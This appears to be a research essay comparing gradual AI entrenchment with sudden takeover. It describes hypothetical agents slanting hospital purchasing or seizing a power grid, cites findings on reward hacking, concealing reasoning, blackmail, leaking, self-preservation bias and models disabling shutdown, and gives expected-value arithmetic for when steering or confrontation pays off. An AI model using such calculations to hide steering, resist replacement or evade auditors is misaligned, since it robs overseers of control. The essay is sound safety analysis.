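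But people can start to depend on an agent before it can do a whole job well. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. If the agents disappeared, the teams could resume office hours, but they would be out of practice and their colleagues would have to wait for help.

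People can also make up for some of an agent's unreliability by correcting its mistakes. This helps the agent stay in use but makes it easier to replace. A hospital manager who corrects the rota every afternoon still knows how to draw one up, and can more easily notice if the agent keeps favouring the same supplier. For deliberate entrenchment, an agent would need to be reliable enough that people stop checking its work.

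A sudden takeover needs more reliability than gradual entrenchment, because nobody will correct the AI's mistakes. Suppose an agent trying to seize the electricity grid has a twenty-step plan in which every step must work. If each step has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has a 36% chance. By contrast, if an agent ordering hospital supplies gets one order in twenty wrong, someone calls the supplier and corrects it.

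Some apparent reliability comes from cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat, such as finding hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. A hospital agent that behaved like this might report shorter waiting lists without shortening them. People could depend on it for a while, but they would probably check far more of its work once they found out.

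### An aim that outlasts a session

One biased purchase order makes little difference to a hospital, but several hundred over two years could leave it with no suppliers whose systems work with a rival's software. That happens only if the orders are all biased the same way. A language model could easily lose track of an aim in that time, because it starts each session with only what it learned in training and the text its software gives it. Anything it worked out in the previous session is gone unless a person or program saved it.

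People do save much of this, since an agent that forgot yesterday's orders would be of little use. Experiments can partly answer how much of an agent's behaviour survives in what people save. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. The agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which sometimes included a cheat that the system had accepted.

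In one experiment, the agents then moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

These agents had picked up a bad habit and had no reason to preserve it. An agent with a hidden aim could write itself a reminder, but the reminder would be in the hospitals' own files, where an auditor might read it. The hospitals might also help the agent by accident. If they gave it a longer memory that held whole conversations instead of short notes, it would probably keep more of its habits.

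Upgrades are harder to survive than the end of a session. If the hospitals install a new model every six months, the aim has to survive about ten changes in five years. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, independently of the others, it would have an 11% chance of surviving them all. In Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment, the researchers trained one model on the other's output. An entrenched agent would have to get its own output into its successor's training data, or rely on its developers to put it there.

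But successive models can share a tendency without passing it on. When the record included one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, and from 44% to 96% and 17% to 58% in two versions of GPT-5.6. Whatever in OpenAI's training produced this tendency evidently persisted through several upgrades. If training also gave each scheduling agent a slight preference for suppliers that worked only with its maker's software, the hospitals would become steadily more dependent on that company. Each new model would inherit the ties its predecessor had built.

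Not every model tended to cut corners. In 84 cases, Vaid showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat that a faulty test had accepted, and the model reported the fault every time. Switching vendors could therefore remove a tendency that had persisted through every upgrade. A shared tendency to cut corners, like a shared mistake, is also much weaker than a shared aim.

An AI attempting a sudden takeover would also have to keep its aim, but it would have a way to protect it. The grid agent copied itself to rented servers abroad, where its developers couldn't retrain it or install a newer version. The hospital agent can't do this and keep its job, because its power comes from its post, and the people who gave it that post can retrain or replace the model.

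### Planning and changing course over years

An agent that buys supplies for hospitals may seem to need a years-long plan to make itself irreplaceable. It would have to accept a slightly worse price today because the contract would make a rival harder to install later. If something unexpected happened, such as a ministry ordering all suppliers to use a common format, it would need a new plan.

The time horizons provide weak evidence about planning of this kind. METR's tasks are pieces of work that can't easily be split up, such as finding a fault in a complex program where each repair reveals another fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems would still count as one-hour tasks. Two years of full-time work takes roughly a hundred times as long as a one-week task, but it is hard to judge the remaining gap from that ratio. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation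 and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, the parts of research that most resemble long-term planning.

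To change course, an agent must notice that something has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra failed to do this in one of Epoch's October tasks, when it ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the November round, models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. An agent that made the same mistake with suppliers might take a delivery strike as proof that its favourite supplier was unreliable.

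Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have nonetheless reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Part of the difficulty is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the result immediately. Nobody can quickly check whether a purchasing decision will make an agent harder to replace years later.

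Entrenchment might not require much planning, though. If an agent preferred suppliers that worked only with its own software, and applied that preference to thousands of separate orders, the hospitals would become tied to it whether or not it planned as far ahead as 2029. Each order would be a short task that current models could do. People would make the long-term decisions to expand the agent's role, sign five-year contracts and let staff leave. But an agent with only a fixed preference would adapt badly. If the ministry imposed its common format, the agent would go on choosing the same suppliers and gain nothing by it.

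A simple preference is less useful for a sudden takeover than for entrenchment, because the steps of a takeover depend on one another and the AI can't rehearse them all together. The grid agent has to prepare for months, judge when its opponents are weakest, and revise its plan without revealing it. The lack of long-range planning is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden takeover than to entrenchment.

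### Knowing who decides

The hospital kept the agent because the head of surgery told the board to expect eighteen months of cancelled operations if it was removed. An agent that understood her influence could make sure her operations always ran on time, while one that didn't might spend its effort impressing the finance department, which had no strong view on whether to keep it.

Organisations give AI agents much of this knowledge in the ordinary course of work. An agent with access to calendars, minutes and email can see who attends the budget meeting and when its own contract runs out. Models can use such clues. In Anthropic's 2025 tests with a fictional company, models learned from its email which executive planned to replace them, but the researchers had put the information there for them to find. In a real hospital, the decisive conversation may happen in person and leave no written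 record.

METR's tests deliberately leave out most of this kind of knowledge. Each task is self-contained, to be fair to both people and agents, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Real work relies on earlier conversations and things colleagues have never written down. Epoch's tasks come closer to real work because models had to gather context as Epoch's staff do. The models did worse when they had to pick up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even though it had many of Epoch's charts to learn from. Inferring what a board cares about from years of minutes would probably be harder than inferring a house style from charts.

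The people who decide whether to keep an agent may also be far removed from the people it works with. Many military staff wanted to keep Claude, but Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic decided the outcome. Understanding every analyst's preferences would have given a model little information about that dispute. OpenAI likewise retired GPT-4o for everyone at once, regardless of what any user's employer thought.

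An agent can survive without understanding the people and institutions around it, because the difficulty of removing it discourages whoever turns out to be in charge. That understanding would matter more to an agent that is in a weak position and needs to win over one or two people, or to one that wants as much influence as it can safely get. A sudden takeover by force requires different information, such as who can cut the power or call out the army. A takeover by lobbying, which Kokotajlo considered, requires the same kind of understanding as entrenchment, but of a whole government instead of a hospital board.

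### Influence that nobody notices

The grid agent can stop hiding once it has locked the operators out, but the hospital agent has to hide its steering for years.

Small risks add up over that time. Suppose the agent makes one slanted decision a week, and each has a 1% chance of exposing the agent. After five years and 260 decisions, the chance that nobody has noticed is about 7%. It could slant fewer decisions, but then it would gain less.

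People can make concealment harder by having other AI systems read an agent's work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That is encouraging, but the reviewer was looking for clear breaches of a written rule in short pieces of code. A choice between two suppliers usually breaks no rule, and there may be a reasonable argument for either.

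An AI reviewer may also be biased. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own work to better work by people. If the hospitals used the same model to choose suppliers and to audit the choices, the auditor might rate the agent's reasoning too highly. A person or a model from another company would be a safer auditor.

Researchers can't easily measure how well current models hide what they are doing, because they can count only the attempts they catch. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate shows that the model often cheats and often fails to hide it. Vaid cites earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models during training when their written reasoning showed signs of cheating. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to do so. The 2026 International AI Safety Report adds that models now distinguish tests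 from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

These findings suggest that models can sometimes conceal a cheat within a single task. To steer a hospital for years, a model would also need to judge what each manager would find suspicious, and current models are weak at judgement in general. A model that already does this well would leave few traces, so the evidence doesn't rule one out, but there is no good reason to think one exists.

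### Acting together

An agent in one group of hospitals could become entrenched without help from its copies elsewhere. AI systems would need similar positions in many organisations to become too hard for a whole society to remove, and a government might start removing them one at a time. The copies would be safer if each avoided mistakes that would draw attention to the others. A sudden takeover usually requires more coordination, because systems in several places have to act at about the same time.

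People supply much of what AI systems need to coordinate. They install the same model in thousands of places, connect agents to one another and give them shared records. Copies can also act alike without communicating, because the same model tends to make the same choice in the same situation.

Vaid's experiments show how quickly behaviour can spread through such a group. They covered 20,111 agents, all instructed not to cheat. In the basic version, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

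Catching the cheats didn't undo their influence. After the AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Some may have copied it simply because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't.

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the recent work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. In this experiment the system accepted none of the work. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

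Vaid's agents didn't need a common plan, or any wish to help one another, to end up behaving alike. If one scheduling agent found a way to meet its targets on paper, others that could read its records might copy it, and hospitals across the country could develop the same fault within weeks. But a group that copies whatever seems to work can't easily pursue a particular outcome, because it would just as readily copy a practice that made the agents easier to replace.

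Honest agents could also disrupt it. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did after a second. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. For the hospitals, approving one bad practice by mistake could therefore do more harm than the practice itself, because other agents would treat the approval as permission.

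A secret plan among many copies would be more fragile than copying, since one agent could expose the rest by reporting it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a faulty test 84 times, which suggests that some current models would report such a plan, at least when they see a plain breach of the rules. Agents that only need to entrench themselves in their own organisations can avoid much of this risk by not communicating with each other.

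### Which abilities bind hardest

The table shows the state of each ability in late 2026. The last column is about dependence that grows without any AI seeking it, as when staff leave and suppliers adapt to an agent that is just good at scheduling.

| Ability | Late 2026 | Needed for sudden takeover? | Needed for dependence without an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Partial: good on well-defined tasks, much worse on real work | Yes, with nobody to correct mistakes | Yes |
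| An aim that persists | Partial within a session, missing across model versions | Yes, but an AI that copied itself elsewhere could avoid upgrades | No |
| Planning over months or years | Partial: up to about a week on well-defined tasks | Yes | No |
| Knowing who decides on replacement | Partial: models can use clues in documents | Mainly for takeover by lobbying | No |
| Influence without notice | Partial: some concealment within a task | Yes, until the AI acts openly | No |
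| Acting with copies | Partial: habits spread, but without a shared plan | Yes, unless one system can win alone | No |

Of these capabilities, an aim that survives upgrades is probably the hardest for an entrenched AI to get. People can make up for weak reliability by correcting mistakes, supply long-term plans by signing contracts, and reveal who makes decisions through the files they share. But they have no reason to preserve an aim they don't know about, and they replace models every few months for unrelated reasons. The main way an aim could survive is if a developer's training gives every new version the same tendency, as OpenAI's training seems to have done with the tendency to copy cheats that had been accepted.

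The ability to influence people without being noticed ranks second, because its difficulty depends on how closely people check. Planning would rank higher for a sudden takeover, but in gradual entrenchment a simple preference repeated in thousands of orders can achieve much of what a plan would.

This ranking is based more on reasoning than on measurement. The evidence on reliability is enough to show that current agents still need people for most open-ended work, even if METR's time horizons are off by a factor of two. The evidence on persistent aims comes from experiments with simple traits and a single handover, and the evidence on concealment is necessarily incomplete. The International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities that a loss of control would require, though they were getting better at working autonomously. The models it assessed could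 do tasks that take several hours, and the best models can now do some that take a week.

The ranking would be easier to trust if someone followed agents in real jobs through several upgrades and checked whether their decisions kept favouring the same outcome. The table more firmly supports the conclusion that today's AI is closest to producing dependence without an aim. In this form of entrenchment, the AI isn't trying to steer anything and only needs to be reliable.

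## When an AI would have reason to try either route

The capability an AI needs to succeed at either route differs from the capability at which it would try. An AI might attempt a takeover with almost no chance of success, or never try to steer a hospital's purchasing even though it could do so for years. If an AI with modest capabilities could become entrenched but had no reason to try, the low threshold for entrenchment would matter much less.

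### The capability at which an AI turns

Sotala uses the term *capability threshold for non-cooperation* for the level of ability at which an AI starts acting against people's interests. He thinks it could be anywhere from very low to very high. He rates it high for the classic violent takeover by a single AI, which fits the expectation that the threshold is higher for a violent takeover than for a gradual one, where people do so much of the work. Two of his other scenarios reverse that order.

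He rates the threshold high for "the gradual takeover" and low for a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs". In that scenario, many groups build AI prototypes with unintended aims. Each prototype works out that a more capable rival may soon exist, which would make its own chances even worse, so it attacks although it expects to lose. People eventually contain these systems, but only after catastrophic damage.

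Sotala attaches these ratings to short sketches and doesn't defend them there, but they make sense given what each AI would give up by acting now. An AI that people rely on more every year has a good position, and its chances will probably improve if it waits, whereas a prototype that expects a rival to overtake it gains nothing by waiting.

### What an AI would weigh

Carlsmith argues that an AI has reason to seek power only if it makes plans and carries them through, and cares about results far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to benefit from stolen computers. An AI that meets these conditions compares its best way of seeking power with its best way of continuing to cooperate. The odds of success affect this choice, as do four attitudes that Carlsmith names.

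- *Satisfaction*: how good cooperating is, from the AI's point of view.
- *Ambition*: how much it values the power it would get.
- *Inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying.
- *Failure aversion*: how much it dislikes trying and failing.

He illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to a fugitive, how she feels about stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

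Suppose an AI values success at 100, cooperation at 60 and failure at 0. An attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth 50 on average, so the AI does better by cooperating. It does better by making the attempt only if the chance of success is above 60%. In general, the chance of success has to exceed (cooperation − failure) ÷ (success − failure). The table uses invented values to show how this threshold changes with the AI's circumstances.

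| Situation | Success | Failure | Cooperation | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| The AI dislikes the lying involved | 80 | 0 | 60 | 75% |
| People offer it better terms | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| People are about to shut it down | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

The last row describes the situation of Sotala's desperate AIs. A weak AI with a one-in-ten chance of success would try only in that case.

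Carlsmith points out that the choice is much simpler for a superintelligent AI that could take over easily and in many ways. It needn't worry about failing and can probably find a method it doesn't object to, so even slight ambition would be enough for it to try. He thinks the classic argument that AI would seek power relies on this extreme case. The low-threshold argument is about much weaker systems, for which all five factors matter.

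### Steps that look like good service

The grid agent has to risk everything in a single night. Once it locks the operators out, they know what it is doing, and they will shut it down if it fails. The hospital agent can become hard to replace without taking that risk. It shortens waiting lists, learns the suppliers' formats and takes on purchasing when the managers offer it. An agent with no hidden aim would do the same, so nobody could detect a hidden aim from these steps, and the agent has no reason to hold back from them.

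The agent takes a risk only when it slants a decision, and the risk may be small. If a manager notices that the agent favours one supplier, she may assume this is a fault and change a setting. Suppose successful steering is worth 70 to the agent, getting caught is worth 55 and honest service is worth 60. The agent is then risking 5 to gain 10, so steering is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than one in three. It stands to gain much less than the grid agent, but it also needs a much lower chance of success.

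The odds an agent would need depend heavily on how people respond. If the hospitals shut down any agent they caught slanting decisions, getting caught would be worth 0 to the agent, and it would have reason to steer only if its odds were above 86%. Treating small misconduct as a glitch therefore encourages an AI that weighs its chances to try steering. But a strict policy would be wasteful if many of the slanted decisions were honest mistakes, and it deters an agent only if the hospitals could cope with the shutdowns.

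### Five years without correction

A few slanted orders won't make the hospitals dependent on the agent, so it has to keep slanting them for years. Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter that someone discovers what it is doing. Its chance of going undetected for five years, or twenty quarters, is then about 36% (0.95^20). If the chance of discovery is 1% a quarter, that rises to about 82%.

Steering is worthwhile for the AI in both cases under the mild response, though only barely at 5%, and in neither case under the strict one. Better auditing and a stricter response can therefore partly substitute for each other.

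This calculation counts an agent's influence only if the agent goes undetected for all five years. An agent caught in the fourth year has already had three years of influence, so steering is more attractive than these figures indicate. The calculation also assumes an aim that lasts five years and the skill to hide it, which current models probably lack.

### When discovery no longer leads to removal

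The agent only has to stay hidden until people would keep it even if they found out what it was doing. If the hospitals come to depend on it within two years, it has to avoid discovery for only eight quarters. Its chance of doing so is about 66% if the risk of discovery is 5% a quarter, and 92% if the risk is 1%. At 1%, steering is now worth trying even under the strict policy, because after two years the hospitals would depend on the agent too much to enforce that policy. When people integrate an AI quickly, they have less time to discover its steering while they can still act on it.

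That point comes later if a rival agent is cheap to install. Discovering that the agent has misled them can also change what people are willing to pay. The board may tolerate £150 million of overpriced supplies, but after learning of the deception, it may suspect that the auditor has found only part of the harm.

The board can also keep the agent and correct it by having it retrained, taking purchasing away or having someone check every order. This might hardly matter to an agent whose only goal is to stay in service. But if the agent's goal is to send money to certain suppliers, correction defeats it as thoroughly as removal would. Correction is usually much easier than removal, so an AI may be safe from removal years before it is safe from correction, if it ever is.

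*the rational king*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that has passed both points. People discover it, but it runs power grids, markets and logistics, so they can't turn it off without shutting down systems they need to live. The AI would still need people to maintain the equipment it runs on, so people could bargain with it, as Mohseni's model suggests.

### Whether a secure AI would fight

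An AI that is safe from removal also has less reason to attempt a sudden takeover. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) provides a simple model that can illustrate this. An AI earns one unit of reward in each time step that it keeps running. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so if γ is 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99% as much as a reward now. In each step, people shut the AI down for good with probability p.

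The AI can instead confront people. It then pays a one-off cost C and loses that step's reward, but afterwards it runs for ever with no risk of shutdown. The two options are worth:

- cooperating: 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))
- confronting: γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 50.25 steps of reward, and confronting is worth 99 minus any losses from the conflict. The AI should therefore confront if those losses are less than 48.75 steps of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept losses of only about 3.7 steps, even if the risk of shutdown were 10%. With a factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, it wouldn't confront even if the conflict itself caused no loss, because it cares too little about the future.

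Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI with enough capability and a long enough horizon will confront people by default. But he assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so his result applies to an AI that can already take over.

He doesn't discuss entrenchment, but his formula can be used to work out how it would change the AI's choice. Suppose people's dependence on the AI cuts the risk of shutdown from 1% per step to 0.1%. Cooperating is then worth about 91, and the AI should fight only if it would lose less than about 8 by doing so. The effect is just as strong if fighting can fail. If fighting itself loses the AI nothing but failure ends in shutdown, the AI needs at least a 51% chance of success to justify fighting when the risk of shutdown is 1%, and 92% when it is 0.1%. This may be why Sotala rates the threshold for non-cooperation so high in his gradual scenario.

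Saklakov's AI gains only safety from taking over, because its reward per step stays the same. If control over people doubled that reward, the entrenched AI would need only a 46% chance of success to have reason to try a takeover. So entrenchment is more likely to dissuade an AI that wants to keep doing its job than one whose ambitions the job can't satisfy.

In the model, people can also choose to act first. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, and both sides know this, people do best to shut it down before it attacks, so a stable peace is impossible. In practice, they might not know what the AI stands to gain. If they also depended on it, shutting it down would be disruptive, and they might put it off in the hope that they were wrong about the threat.

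### The price of patience

In Saklakov's model, an AI fights at once or never, because waiting brings no advantage. He notes that this would change if the AI grew more capable over time. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an advanced AI would have good reason to wait. It might be functionally immortal, so it would lose little by waiting decades. Meanwhile, it could gather resources, win trust and become part of energy grids, finance and healthcare, until people could hardly resist it.

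This resembles what Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that Bostrom's definition doesn't require the early cooperation to be part of a plan. A hospital agent might serve honestly for years, with no plot for an auditor to find, and turn only when its position made that worthwhile.

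Waiting is risky, however. Even at a 1% risk of discovery per quarter, an AI that steered its own entrenchment throughout would have only about a 30% chance of going undiscovered for thirty years. It could lower the risk by doing nothing suspicious, but it would then depend on people to entrench it by accident. Rivals are another danger. Sotala describes two AI systems that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so both may act before they are ready.

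Replacement may be the biggest problem for an AI taking the gradual route. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that an AI has reason to pretend to share its trainers' goals only if it expects the threat of modification to end at some point. Because this depends on what the AI expects, a system that wrongly believes its chance has come might act too early. The hospital agent is due for an upgrade within six months, so it can't wait decades. Unless it expects its successor to share its aim, it is in much the same position as Sotala's desperate AIs.

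Frequent upgrades therefore give an AI less reason to entrench itself gradually and more reason to attempt a takeover early and badly prepared. This is probably a good trade while models are too weak to do much damage, but it would be a worse one if a failed attempt could kill people.

### What models do when they face replacement

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", the best-known test of how models behave when someone is about to replace them. Anthropic had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to wipe the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Five leading models tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs. Some models did so even when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would share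 their goals. In control runs, the models almost never misbehaved.

A threat wasn't always necessary. In another scenario, nobody planned to replace the models, but their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to an apparent competitor, in 4% to 100% of runs depending on the model.

The models that faced replacement were in the position in the last row of the table, with hours left and little to lose. The researchers had also narrowed their options, for example with emails showing that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. Some models suspected a test, and they behaved better when they did. The blackmail is therefore evidence about last-resort attempts. The leaks come closer to what a model might do when it isn't under threat,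 but leaking a document once is much simpler than steering decisions for years.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against blackmail in these tests, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of that work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that newer models still misbehave in other staged scenarios, though the researchers were searching for failures.

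*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a role-swap test that comes closer to entrenchment. Each of 23 models faced 1,000 made-up decisions about whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. The model made each decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Each system's score stayed the same when the roles were swapped, so a consistent model would give the same answer both times.

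Thirteen of the 23 models contradicted themselves in more than 40% of cases, arguing for keeping the old system when they played it and for replacing it when they played the newcomer. The highest rate was 78%, for a version of Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often invented switching costs and operational risks when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they played the newcomer. Many still did this when the researchers described the old system as a known security risk.

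A hospital agent could do the same when the board asks how hard the agent would be to replace. It would need no secret plan, and its estimate would look like ordinary caution to anyone who checked it. The head of surgery's forecast of eighteen months of cancelled operations could have come from one of the agent's reports.

The test doesn't show that models want to survive, because they may just have argued for whichever side they were told to play. Models that Migliarini and colleagues asked to judge as outsiders also often kept the old system if the improvement was small, so some of the reluctance was reasonable. A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement either. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it.

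The hospitals might ask a second AI to check the agent's estimate, but models sometimes protect one another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at two University of California campuses gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, for instance by introducing errors or disabling the shutdown process. The rate reached 99% in some conditions, and models also protected themselves more when another model was present.

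These scenarios were also staged, and an auditor in a real hospital might behave differently. But if a sympathetic auditor cut the risk of discovery from 5% a quarter to 1%, the agent's chance of steering for five years would rise from 36% to 82%. The board would do better to ask someone who has run an operating theatre without the agent, while the hospital still employs such a person.

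## Whether a lower threshold means an earlier date

Even if entrenchment needs less capability than a sudden takeover, it could happen later because people may take years to become dependent on a system. An AI that could overpower governments might need only months to prepare.

### Two thresholds and a delay

Entrenchment comes first only if the integration lag is shorter than the time AI takes to get from the lower capability threshold to the higher one.

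Entrenchment can require less capability than a takeover and still come later, because a society takes time to become dependent on AI. Suppose AI reaches the entrenchment threshold in 2028 and a society takes five years to depend on it, so entrenchment arrives in 2033. If AI reaches the takeover threshold two years after the entrenchment threshold, a takeover becomes possible in 2030, three years before entrenchment. If the gap is eight years, a takeover becomes possible only in 2036, three years after entrenchment.

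A takeover can also take time to prepare. The grid agent spent months working its way into power networks and ports, and an AI that had to replace human workers would first need enough robots. So entrenchment comes first if the lag is shorter than the gap plus the takeover's preparation time. A few months of preparation would rarely change which comes first, but ten years of building robots could.

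### Inheriting a predecessor's place

Part of the lag may already have passed when a sufficiently capable model appears. When the hospitals upgrade their scheduling agent, the new version gets the old one's logins, budget and contracts on its first day. Suppose they installed their first agent in 2025, and neither it nor its early successors had any aim beyond good scheduling. The version that arrives in 2028 is the first that could steer. By then the hospitals have spent three years building their work around its predecessors, so they depend on it by 2030 instead of 2033.

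| Gap between thresholds | Takeover becomes possible | Entrenchment with the full five-year lag | Entrenchment if three years have already passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2030 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 8 years | 2036 | 2033 | 2030 |

With the three-year head start, the short-gap case becomes a tie. An honest agent can therefore help a dishonest successor without either of them planning it.

Older technologies also constrained what came after them. Jedlička points out that American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory hastened the spread of a single standard. Later locomotives had to fit the existing track. He expects early decisions about how to train and govern AI to affect later systems in a similar way.

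Some of the lag has probably passed already. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than people's ability to guard against the risks. It is hard to convert this into years, because most adoption figures count users, many of whom could easily stop using AI.

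The head start in the table shortens the wait for entrenchment, but it may also bring a takeover forward, because later models can inherit control from earlier ones. For example, the first model able to seize an electricity grid would have fewer defences to break through if its predecessors were already running part of it.

### How long the gap might be

Nobody has measured the gap, because nobody knows exactly where either threshold lies. The closest evidence is about how fast AI is improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.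 METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

A doubling would reverse the order in the long-gap case, because eight years of progress at the old pace would take four, which is less than the five-year lag. The order changes once progress is more than 1.6 times as fast (8 ÷ 5). METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Which outcome comes first is therefore uncertain, since the range includes values above and below 1.6. Outsiders can't check much of the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

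In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' work to double the pace of AI progress. AI capability depends on computing power and on the methods for using it. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. She calls this figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

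If the acceleration feeds on itself, the gap could be very short. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development, at which point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such an AI might be able to attempt a takeover long before most hospitals had finished installing earlier AI systems.

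These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened timelines only slightly. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up from AI that even the most aggressive of these forecasts had given less than a 4% chance. It would be unwise to rely on such forecasts for a comparison that a difference of two or three years could decide.

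Their earlier scenario, AI 2027, allowed one year to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the year becomes about a year and a half. That is still much shorter than a five-year lag, but the grading covers only the period before the takeoff, so it can't confirm how fast the takeoff would be.

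Anthropic's own measure of automation has also risen quickly. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

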